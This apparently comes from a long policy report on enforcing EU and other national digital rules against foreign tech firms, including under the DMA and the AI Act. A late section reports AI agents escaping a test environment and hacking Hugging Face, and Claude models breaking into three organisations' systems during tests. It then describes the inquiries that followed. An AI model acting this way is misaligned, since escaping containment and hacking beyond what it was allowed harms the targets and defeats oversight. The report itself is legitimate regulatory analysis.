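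Governments sometimes press companies into informal agreements instead of issuing formal orders. Natasha Tusikov's book *Chokepoints* describes how payment firms, search engines and online marketplaces act against sellers of counterfeit goods, much of it under such agreements. This can be faster than going to court, but an innocent seller who loses an account may have no judge to appeal to. Many of the biggest intermediaries are American, which gives Washington more influence over them than other governments have. A smaller country that wants an app removed usually has to ask Apple and Google, which are also foreign, and its leverage depends on how much business they do in that country.

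### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), better known as the Digital Markets Act, replaces case-by-case argument with duties that the EU sets in advance. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses need to reach their customers, wherever those companies are based. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

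- **Size.** It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also offer the same service in at least three EU countries.
- **Reach.** The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Staying power.** It has had that many users in each of the last three years.

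A company that meets all three has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that it is an exception, but the Commission may quickly reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A company may not split a service into smaller parts to stay below the thresholds. The Commission can also designate a smaller company after an investigation.

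Mak lists the first six gatekeepers, designated in September 2023, as Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Booking.com followed in May 2024. None of the first six is European, so the EU was regulating almost only foreign companies. Mak points out that this gives European enforcement a political side that American cases against the same companies lack.

Gatekeepers have six months from designation to comply. They may not combine a person's data from different services without consent, or rank their own products above competitors' just because they own them. They must let users delete most preinstalled apps and get new ones from other app stores. Their messaging services must let users exchange messages with people on rival services, starting with texts between two people, then group chats after two years and calls after four. These rules require changes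 to the products themselves, and paying a fine does not exempt a company from making them.

The speed of the Digital Markets Act is a reaction to slow competition cases like Intel's. AMD complained about Intel in October 2000, the European Commission fined Intel in May 2009, and the courts were still considering the fine in 2017. In such cases the Commission has to prove that a company dominates its market and that its conduct can harm competition. Under the Act it doesn't have to prove either, and it aims to decide within 12 months of opening proceedings whether a gatekeeper has broken the rules.

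Brookings describes this as moving the burden of proof from the government to the companies, which is partly right. A gatekeeper must "ensure and demonstrate compliance", report on its measures every year, and appoint compliance officers who are independent of its business operations. But to punish a company, the Commission still has to find a breach, share its preliminary findings with the company, and defend the decision in court if the company appeals.

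The Commission can demand access to a gatekeeper's data and algorithms, and information about how the company tests them. It can also inspect premises, with help from national police if the company resists. Inspections work for offices in the EU, but for a headquarters in California the Commission relies on written demands backed by fines.

The maximum penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach. The last column applies them to an invented company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion:

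| Conduct | Maximum penalty | For the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information or refusing an inspection | 1% of worldwide annual turnover | €1 billion |
| Breaking one of the duties | 10% | €10 billion |
| Repeating the same or a similar breach, on the same service, within eight years | 20% | €20 billion |
| Continuing to defy an order | 5% of average daily turnover, for each day | About €13.7 million a day |

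After three findings of non-compliance within eight years, the Commission can investigate whether the company has kept or strengthened its position. If it has, the Commission can impose further changes on the company's conduct or structure and temporarily ban it from buying other digital businesses. The act does not provide for banning the service. The Commission can suspend a duty if, because of exceptional circumstances outside the company's control, complying would make its EU business unviable.

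### Comply, ignore or leave

How a company responds depends on what each option costs. Suppose that a foreign company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and makes a profit of €600 million a year in the EU. The EU introduces a new rule. All the figures here are invented:

- Obeying the rule in the EU would reduce the company's EU profit by €100 million a year.
- Applying the same rule in the rest of the world would cost it another €60 million in lost profit.
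- Keeping a separate version of its product for the EU would instead cost €90 million.
- If it ignored the rule, it would have a 50% chance each year of a €500 million fine, so the expected fine is €250 million.

The company's yearly profit from the EU, after subtracting these costs, would be:

comply everywhere: 600 − 100 − 60 = €440 million

comply only in the EU: 600 − 100 − 90 = €410 million

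ignore the rule: 600 − 250 = €350 million

leave the EU: €0

It would apply the rule everywhere, although the EU required this only for the EU. Small changes in the situation lead to different choices:

| Situation (profits in € millions) | Comply everywhere | Comply only in the EU or country | Ignore | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 440 | 410 | 350 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
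| Applying the rule elsewhere costs 300 instead of 60 | 200 | 410 | 350 | 0 | Comply only in the EU |
| Chance of a fine falls to 20% | 440 | 410 | 500 | 0 | Ignore |
| A country with a tenth of the EU's market makes the rule | −10 | −40 | −190 | 0 | Leave |

In the second case, the rule might ban a profitable kind of advertising. The company would then rather pay for a separate European version than give up that income everywhere. In the third, the law and the maximum fine are unchanged, but the regulator catches fewer offenders. Once the chance of a €500 million fine falls below 32%, the expected fine is less than the €160 million cost of obeying, so it is cheaper to ignore the rule.

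The small country can threaten the same fine, but the company earns only €60 million a year there. Raising the fine would not help, because the company would still prefer to leave. Local profit therefore limits how much a government can make a company spend on obeying future rules. The limit is higher if the company has factories, data centres or staff in the country that it cannot easily move. Leaving also does not cancel a fine the company already owes.

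Companies also think about precedent. If a company accepts a rule in one country, other countries may ask for the same, so it may fight even a rule that it could easily obey.

### The Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the pattern in the first row of the table. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that the EU can spread its rules without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* contrasts this with rules that governments agree on together and rules that one government imposes abroad through sanctions. The EU sets the conditions for selling in its own market, and companies follow them in other markets because it suits them.

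Bradford identifies five conditions for this:

1. **Market size.** The EU market must be valuable enough that companies want to be in it. In the example, this is the €600 million profit.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The EU needs the expertise and legal powers to write rules and punish those who break them. A weak regulator produces the 20% chance of a fine, and the company ignores the rule.
3. **Strict rules.** A product that meets the EU's standard should usually satisfy other countries' standards as well. If another country is stricter, companies have more reason to build their worldwide product around that country's rules.
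4. **Inelastic targets.** Those whom the EU regulates must be unable to escape by moving elsewhere. An investor can move money to another country, but a company cannot move its European customers.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Making separate versions for different markets must be impossible or more expensive than applying the EU rule everywhere. In the example, the separate version costs €90 million and the worldwide change only €60 million.

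Scholars describe the fourth condition differently. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes it as producers being unable to divert their business from the EU. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) says that regulation must not greatly change demand for the product. The two are connected, since a company has more reason to leave if a rule drives away its customers. But Crum's version can hold when Almada's does not, because customers may stop buying a product even when its maker has nowhere else to sell it.

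Companies sometimes apply an EU rule worldwide, which researchers call the de facto Brussels Effect. Crum gives the example of Apple and Google, which adopted GDPR standards for their global markets. In the de jure Brussels Effect, other governments copy the EU rule into their own law. California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's 2020 privacy law, for example, drew on the GDPR. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already follows the EU rule everywhere may lobby its own government to impose it on competitors that do not.

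Outside the EU, a company that follows an EU rule by choice can stop at any time without breaking the law. Once Brazil copies the rule into its own law, Brazilian regulators and courts can enforce it against companies that the EU cannot reach. But they will enforce the Brazilian version, and only as strictly as Brazil wants.

A law's similarity to the EU's also does not prove that the EU's market power caused it. Crum describes an alternative theory, experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch the results and borrow what works. Under this theory, the EU and other governments learn from each other, and countries with different needs may keep different rules. Almada adds that some governments avoid European models because they want to make their own decisions about technology, while others lack the experts to apply them.

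### Adequacy decisions

The GDPR also gives the EU a way to influence foreign governments directly. It restricts sending personal data out of the EU, but the Commission can issue an "adequacy decision" that lifts most of the restrictions for a country whose law protects the data well enough. The EU's highest court has interpreted "adequate" to mean "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own protection, so the country does not have to copy the GDPR word for word. The Commission examines the country's privacy law, whether it has an independent regulator, whether people can go to court, and how easily its security services can obtain the data.

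Without an adequacy decision, companies can still send data, usually under standard contracts that the Commission has approved. They must then check whether the other country's laws would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. This costs money and leaves them at legal risk if a regulator later disagrees, so businesses in the other country have reason to want a decision. Before the Commission approved Japan in 2019, Japan adopted additional binding rules for data arriving from the EU.

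The Digital Markets Act threatens individual companies with penalties, whereas an adequacy decision benefits every company in a country whose government meets the standard. The Commission reviews these decisions at least every four years and can withdraw them, so a country has a continuing reason to keep its protections. The EU's highest court can also annul a decision, as it has done twice with arrangements for the United States. But cutting off data flows would hurt European companies as well as foreign ones, so the Commission is reluctant to do this to a major trading partner.

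## How well have cross-border digital rules held?

Large companies that earn money in Europe have generally changed their products when the EU ordered them to, though often late and only for European users. Companies with no money or staff in Europe have mostly ignored European fines. Since 2025 the US government has also made enforcement riskier by threatening tariffs on countries that fine or tax American technology companies.

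### Apple, Meta and Google

Google in July 2026 became the third company to be fined under the Digital Markets Act, after Apple and Meta, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). The four fines so far come to €1.59 billion:

| Company | Fine | What the Commission objected to | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | €500 million, April 2025 | Stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere | Changed its EU terms, later reached a compromise |
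| Meta | €200 million, April 2025 | Making users pay or else accept personalised advertising | Agreed to offer less personalised advertising from January 2026 |
| Google (Search) | €460 million, July 2026 | Ranking its own services above those of rivals | Redesigned its results in the EU in September 2026 |
| Google (Play) | €430 million, July 2026 | Restricting developers' outside offers and charging too much for them | Changed its terms, which the Commission is assessing |

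These fines are far below the legal maximum. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the search fine at 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent, Alphabet. The ceiling is 10%. Google had more to fear from the order that came with the fine, which gave it 60 days to comply or face daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Rijo's percentage makes it possible to estimate how large those could have been:

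€460 million ÷ 0.0013 ≈ €354 billion turnover a year

€354 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €48 million a day

At that rate, Google would have paid the search fine over again in less than ten days.

Google introduced its new results page on 8 September, about two weeks before the deadline. A specialised search engine, such as a hotel comparison site, now appears at the top, with two more below it in less detail. Google's own display of hotels, airlines and restaurants comes after these, without real-time prices. Google told Reuters that this was the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history (Foo, *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*). It also said that users outside the EU would see no change. Google chose to comply only in the EU, so there was no de facto Brussels Effect.

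The Commission took 28 months to reach these decisions, although it aims for 12. Google had begun testing changes before the fines, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) credits it with "substantial progress". Google and the Commission are still discussing how the ranking rule applies to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results. Even so, the process was quick by the standards of competition law. In an older case about Android, Google's phone software, the Commission imposed a fine in 2018, and the EU's highest court did not dismiss Google's last appeal until 2 July 2026.

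Apple and Meta settled much of their disputes with the Commission by negotiation. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises both compromises. Customers get a negotiated change sooner, but nobody outside the talks can easily tell whether the company has met the law's standard or only done enough for the Commission to close the case.

On 8 July 2026, the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its gatekeeper status, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* (2026).

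### Holding a product back

Apple resisted in another way when it announced in June 2026 that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Europeans could still have it on Macs, whose operating system the Commission has not designated under the act. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames regulators for rejecting every proposal it made for supporting rival assistants safely. A Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

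Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, so Apple can hardly leave the market. Withholding one feature costs it much less and turns some of its customers against the regulator. Companies have often released withheld products in the EU later. Meta's social network Threads arrived there in December 2023, five months after its American launch, and Apple's first iPhone AI features were also about five months late.

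The Commission has maintained its underlying demand. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give competing AI services the same access to Android features as its own AI services, and to share search data with rival search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### Fines under the EU's other digital laws

The quickest success under the Digital Services Act came without a fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users rewards for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok stopped them within days and in August made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The feature was new, and TikTok gave up little revenue by dropping it.

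The Commission issued the first fine under this law in December 2025. It fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for misleading users with its paid "verified" badges, keeping a poor public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted data. It had opened the case two years earlier.

The GDPR has produced larger fines, including one of €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland's regulator handles many of these cases because the companies have their European headquarters there. It can reach their property and revenue, but appeals can still delay payment for years.

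### Brazil's block of X

Brazil went further than the EU has and excluded a large foreign company altogether. In 2024, Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused and in August closed its Brazilian office, leaving the court without a local representative to hold responsible. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. When it did not, he ordered internet providers to block the site from 30 August, and a panel of the court unanimously upheld the order.

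The court also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider that Musk also controls, and took a total of about 18 million reais from the accounts of X and Starlink. Starlink objected that it was a separate company with other shareholders. It at first refused to block X for its customers, but later complied.

X held out for less than six weeks. It suspended the accounts, appointed a representative and settled fines of 28.6 million reais, about $5 million, and Moraes lifted the block on 8 October. Losing its audience in Brazil mattered more than the fines, which were trivial for Musk. X had more than 20 million users there, and some had started moving to its competitor Bluesky.

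The block worked because Brazil's internet providers obeyed and the court was willing to upset millions of people. It also harmed civil liberties. Moraes threatened to fine anyone who used a VPN to reach X 50,000 reais a day, and critics objected to one judge having so much power over political speech. A government could use the same method to enforce a bad order.

Other governments have hesitated to exclude companies from their markets. President Trump, for example, put off enforcing the 2024 TikTok law for a year while he negotiated a deal.

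### Companies with nothing to seize

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs from the internet so that police can identify people by their faces. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it between 2022 and 2024, and France added a penalty for ignoring its order. The fines and penalty total about €96 million. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and the GDPR did not apply to it. It has not paid, and regulators have found no practical way to make it delete Europeans' photographs.

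Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because the company's customers were foreign police forces, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British law did cover Clearview's activities. The ruling did not give the regulator any assets to collect from, and American courts do not normally enforce other countries' fines.

Regulators and privacy campaigners have looked for others to hold responsible besides Clearview. The Dutch data protection authority warned that Dutch organisations could be fined for using Clearview, and said it was examining whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors took it up, the managers might have to avoid travelling to Europe. That would be a burden on them, but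 it would not remove any photographs from Clearview's database.

The British media regulator Ofcom had the same difficulty with 4chan, an American message board. Britain's Online Safety Act covers foreign sites with many British users, and Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content. When 4chan did not provide it, Ofcom fined the site £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 for each further day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. The site had already sued Ofcom in an American federal court, arguing that Britain was violating its right to free speech.

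Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a British court to make payment firms, advertisers and internet providers cut off a site, but this does little to a site whose users know how to get around a block. Several smaller sites responded to the act by blocking British visitors themselves, which protects people in Britain but leaves the sites unchanged elsewhere.

### Can one country's order apply worldwide?

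Courts in Canada and the EU have ruled differently on whether Google must remove search results worldwide. The Canadian case began with Equustek, a small maker of networking equipment in British Columbia. Its former distributor, Datalink, had passed off Equustek's products as its own, then left the province and kept selling online despite court orders. Google removed 345 Datalink pages from its Canadian search results, but buyers abroad, and Canadians who used another version of Google, could still find them.

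A court in British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, and in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to search results in Canada would not have stopped the harm. The majority added that Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it would break another country's law.

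Google went to a federal court in California, which ruled that the Canadian order was unenforceable in the United States because American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content. Google then asked the Canadian court to lift the order. The judge refused in 2018 because American law allowed Google to list the pages but did not require it to. The US Supreme Court had used the same reasoning against the London reinsurers in 1993.

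The European case concerned the "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results of searches for their name. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100,000 in 2016 for not removing such links worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links from all EU versions of its search engine and seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The court noted that countries balance privacy against access to information differently, and that some recognise no right to be forgotten.

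The judges still left national authorities free to issue a worldwide order after weighing the rights involved. But few governments would want such orders to become common, because a country with harsh limits on speech could then demand that Google hide political material from everyone. Equustek's claim was easier for other countries to accept because nearly all of them forbid selling another company's product under a false name.

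### Washington's response

Most of the companies in these cases are American, and since 2025 the US government has increasingly treated foreign digital rules as attacks on American trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. He was proposing to use control over chips to protect companies from rules that other countries enforce through access to their markets.

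Pressure on the EU grew with each fine. Less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for what it called censorship of American viewpoints. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act. The others ran organisations that study or oppose online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was a legal US resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

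Brazil's judge, Moraes, fared worse. In July 2025 the United States imposed financial sanctions on him and raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%. It cited his orders to American platforms, but its main complaint was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. It lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December.

The day after the EU fined Google in July 2026, Trump announced a trade investigation under Section 301, a 1974 law that permits tariffs against unfair foreign practices. He predicted that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative (USTR), said the fine "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). He also complained that the EU's various fines on Google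 exceeded 2% of the EU budget (Feng, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

A tariff is a powerful response because, as a trade specialist quoted by Feng points out, it would hurt European exporters with no connection to technology. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. One additional percentage point of tariff on those goods would cost importers and exporters around €5 billion a year, or six times the Google fines. Carmakers and winegrowers would then have a reason to ask their governments why the Commission is pursuing Google.

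Despite the threat, Google was still bound by the EU's orders in the autumn, and it changed its search page six weeks after Trump's announcement. The United States did propose a 15% tariff on the EU in November 2026, but on a different ground, excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies (USTR, 2026). According to Feng (2026), in *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*, the rate matches the ceiling in the July 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States, and a hearing is set for 25 January 2027.

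### Canada's digital services tax

Canada gave way to a similar threat within days. It had passed a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. American companies expected to owe about $2 billion. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and on 29 June Canada announced that it would cancel the tax. The talks resumed, but Trump broke them off again in October over a Canadian television advertisement against tariffs.

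France has kept the 3% digital tax it introduced in 2019. In June 2026, Trump threatened France with a 100% tariff on its wine, then extended the threat to any EU country planning a new digital tax, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports. Unlike Canada, France is protected by the EU, which negotiates trade as a bloc and can retaliate as one. Canada also sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth.

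### Has the EU softened its rules?

The Commission insists that its digital laws are not up for negotiation, and its record since 2025 mostly supports this. It has fined four American companies under the two newest laws, and in September 2025 it also fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case about advertising technology. However, it postponed the Google decision for several days after its trade commissioner reportedly raised concerns about the talks with Washington.

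The EU has shown signs of caution. Its fines have stayed small, and it has preferred compromises to daily penalties. In its trade deal with the United States, it confirmed that it would not make large platforms pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Feng's outlet, Yicai, reported in October 2026 that the EU was considering a tax on all large companies to avoid singling out American technology firms and angering the White House. The Commission also proposed loosening parts of the GDPR in November 2025, though European businesses had been asking for simpler rules anyway.

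The European Commission's first review of the Digital Markets Act, in April 2026, offers mixed evidence of how well the law has held. The Commission concluded that the law "remains fit for purpose" (*Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose*, 2026). Many of those consulted wanted to extend it to AI and cloud computing, but the Commission will concentrate on enforcing the law's existing duties, according to Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026). The European Parliament wants faster enforcement, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas's *Two years of DMA* (2026).

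### Who copied the Digital Markets Act?

Several governments have borrowed the idea of setting duties for large platforms in advance. None has copied the EU law whole:

| Country | Progress | Main difference from the EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | In force since January 2025 | The regulator writes separate duties for each company it designates |
| Japan | Fully in force since December 2025 | Covers only smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines |
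| South Korea | Bills stalled | In 2024 the government dropped advance designation in favour of amending its competition law |
| India | Draft published in March 2024, then set aside for more study | Close to the EU's model of thresholds and general duties |
| Brazil | Government bill sent to Congress in September 2025 | The competition authority would choose duties company by company |

Japan shows why a local law matters. Apple opened European iPhones to other companies' app stores in March 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, but it did not do the same in Japan until Japan's own law took effect 21 months later. The Japanese law gives Apple and Google more room than the European one to justify restrictions on grounds such as security and the protection of children, and it bases fines on sales in Japan instead of worldwide turnover.

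American pressure is easiest to see in South Korea. In a joint statement on trade in November 2025, the Korean government promised that its platform rules would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. That promise makes it hard to pass a law aimed at the largest platforms, since several of them are American. But the government had retreated from designating platforms in advance more than a year earlier, before Trump returned to office, and Korean internet companies also opposed the plan. India's draft had opponents at home too, though India did abolish its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, while it was negotiating with Washington.

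### Protection for consumers or an attack on American companies?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, calls rules like these "non-tariff attacks". It argues that the EU sets thresholds that catch successful American companies but spare their European rivals, then takes the American companies' money through fines. ITIF therefore sees the American tariff threats as a defence against coercion. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), in Brussels, is more concerned about harm to Europe. Before the Digital Markets Act became law, ECIPE projected tens of billions of euros in lost output because companies would offer fewer and less efficient services. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports a similar complaint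 from industry groups about the 2026 review of the Act.

The delay of Siri AI is good evidence for ECIPE's concern, since Europeans are going without a product that others can have. Google's claim that earlier changes cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30% is harder to judge, because some of that traffic may have gone to the comparison sites the law is meant to help, and Google has an interest in making the loss look large.

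Defenders reply that the thresholds are not based on nationality. They cover China's ByteDance and Amsterdam-based Booking.com, though Booking.com has an American parent. American authorities have also sued Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta over their market power, and an American court has ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. The European consumer organisation BEUC points to the law's early successes and wants it strengthened. The digital rights network EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) blames lax enforcement and political interference for the companies' continuing dominance.

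ITIF is right that the burden falls mostly on American companies, but this does not show that Europe chose the rules for that reason. The largest platforms are American, so any law regulating the largest platforms will have this effect.

### Reach and protection

Clearview has ignored European regulators for years, but it has been easier to hold to account in its own country. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses throughout the United States. Americans whose faces it had collected later won a 23% stake in the company, because it did not have enough cash to compensate them. Illinois, with about 13 million people, got further than the EU, with 450 million, because its courts could take the company's property.

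A regulator can enforce its rules through a company's revenue instead of its property, as happened with Google and X, if it is willing to cut that revenue off. This is harder when the company has a powerful home government behind it. American pressure has been most effective against a country that depends heavily on American trade, and against taxes and bills that were not yet in operation. It has been less effective against EU orders already in force, which a company must obey even while a trade dispute continues. The full effect of this pressure is hard to measure, because there is no fine or judgment to count when a regulator decides not to open a case.

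## Does market access already give governments a hold on AI developers?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to fine developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based, and to make them withdraw a model from the European market. It has since questioned more than 30 companies, but by early December it had not fined any of them or opened a formal investigation.

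### Which developers does the AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether paid or free. A company in San Francisco or Hangzhou can fall under it without having a European office. For AI systems, the products that companies build on models, the Act also applies when only the output is used in the EU. If an American firm uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer, the Act covers the firm because the employer uses the ranking in the EU.

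Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, respect EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, one that could affect the EU as a whole. Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the official text of the Act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, though the developer can argue that the model is an exception.

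The AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, as the GDPR does, and to do so before they offer a model there. It goes further than the GDPR by requiring the representative to resign if the developer seems to be breaking the law, and to tell the regulator why. A developer whose representative resigns for this reason cannot lawfully launch another model in the EU until it appoints a new one.

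### The Commission's powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer must give them access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can then ask the developer to obey the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

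In this respect the AI Act is stricter than the Digital Markets Act, which does not provide for taking a service off the market. The fines are lower, though. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

Any company smaller than that can lose at most €15 million. This could ruin a small firm, but a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales could treat it as a minor expense.

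In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office stronger powers, including searches of business premises in the EU and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers cover AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own models, but not the models themselves. To find out how a company trained a model in California, the AI Office still depends on written questions and the access the developer gives it.

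The Next Web reported in the summer of 2026 that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Developers could still refuse access then, but since August they risk a fine if they do.

The AI Office is also small. It had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

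### Who signed the code, and what did the EU postpone?

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed. These four still have to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that they do.

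The July regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

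### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents that became public just before the new powers took effect were their first test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Europe had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog.

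OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In August the Commission sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 developers in America, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes these requests as the Commission's first regulatory step under the AI Act.

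According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office had decided by October that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were not enough, and it sent both companies formal requests. Among other things, the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, and whether the hacks had affected any organisation based in the EU.

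*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover tests inside a laboratory?

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case, because the Act exempts research. It exempts models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so on this reading the Act did not apply to them.

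People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's text gives this view some support. A developer of a model with systemic risk must assess risks from its "development" as well as from its sale and use, and that word would mean little if the duty began only at release. It is also hard to argue that a model exists only for research if the company intends to sell it. If either company was testing a model it had already released, the exemption for work before release would not apply.

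The Act's preamble is ambiguous about whether the law covers unreleased models. It describes product testing before release as outside the law, but also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Only the EU's courts can settle the question.

If the companies win, Europe will have a hold on developers only once a model goes on sale, and not during the earlier period, when a developer knows least about what the new model can do. A win for the Commission would make a company that sells in Europe answerable for what happens in its laboratory in California. Market access would then be much more useful for enforcing safety rules, though still only against companies that sell in Europe.

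### Italy's orders and China's registration system

Individual countries have acted faster with older laws. On 30 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable there. OpenAI wanted Italian customers and could make changes cheaply, so it restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form Europeans could use to object to OpenAI training on their data.

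DeepSeek was less cooperative. When the same regulator questioned it in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, and the regulator ordered it to stop handling Italians' data. But DeepSeek had published the model's parameters, and within days Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model on their cloud services. This did not defeat the purpose of the order, because the regulator was worried about personal data going to China, but the order would have achieved very little if the concern had been what the model could do.

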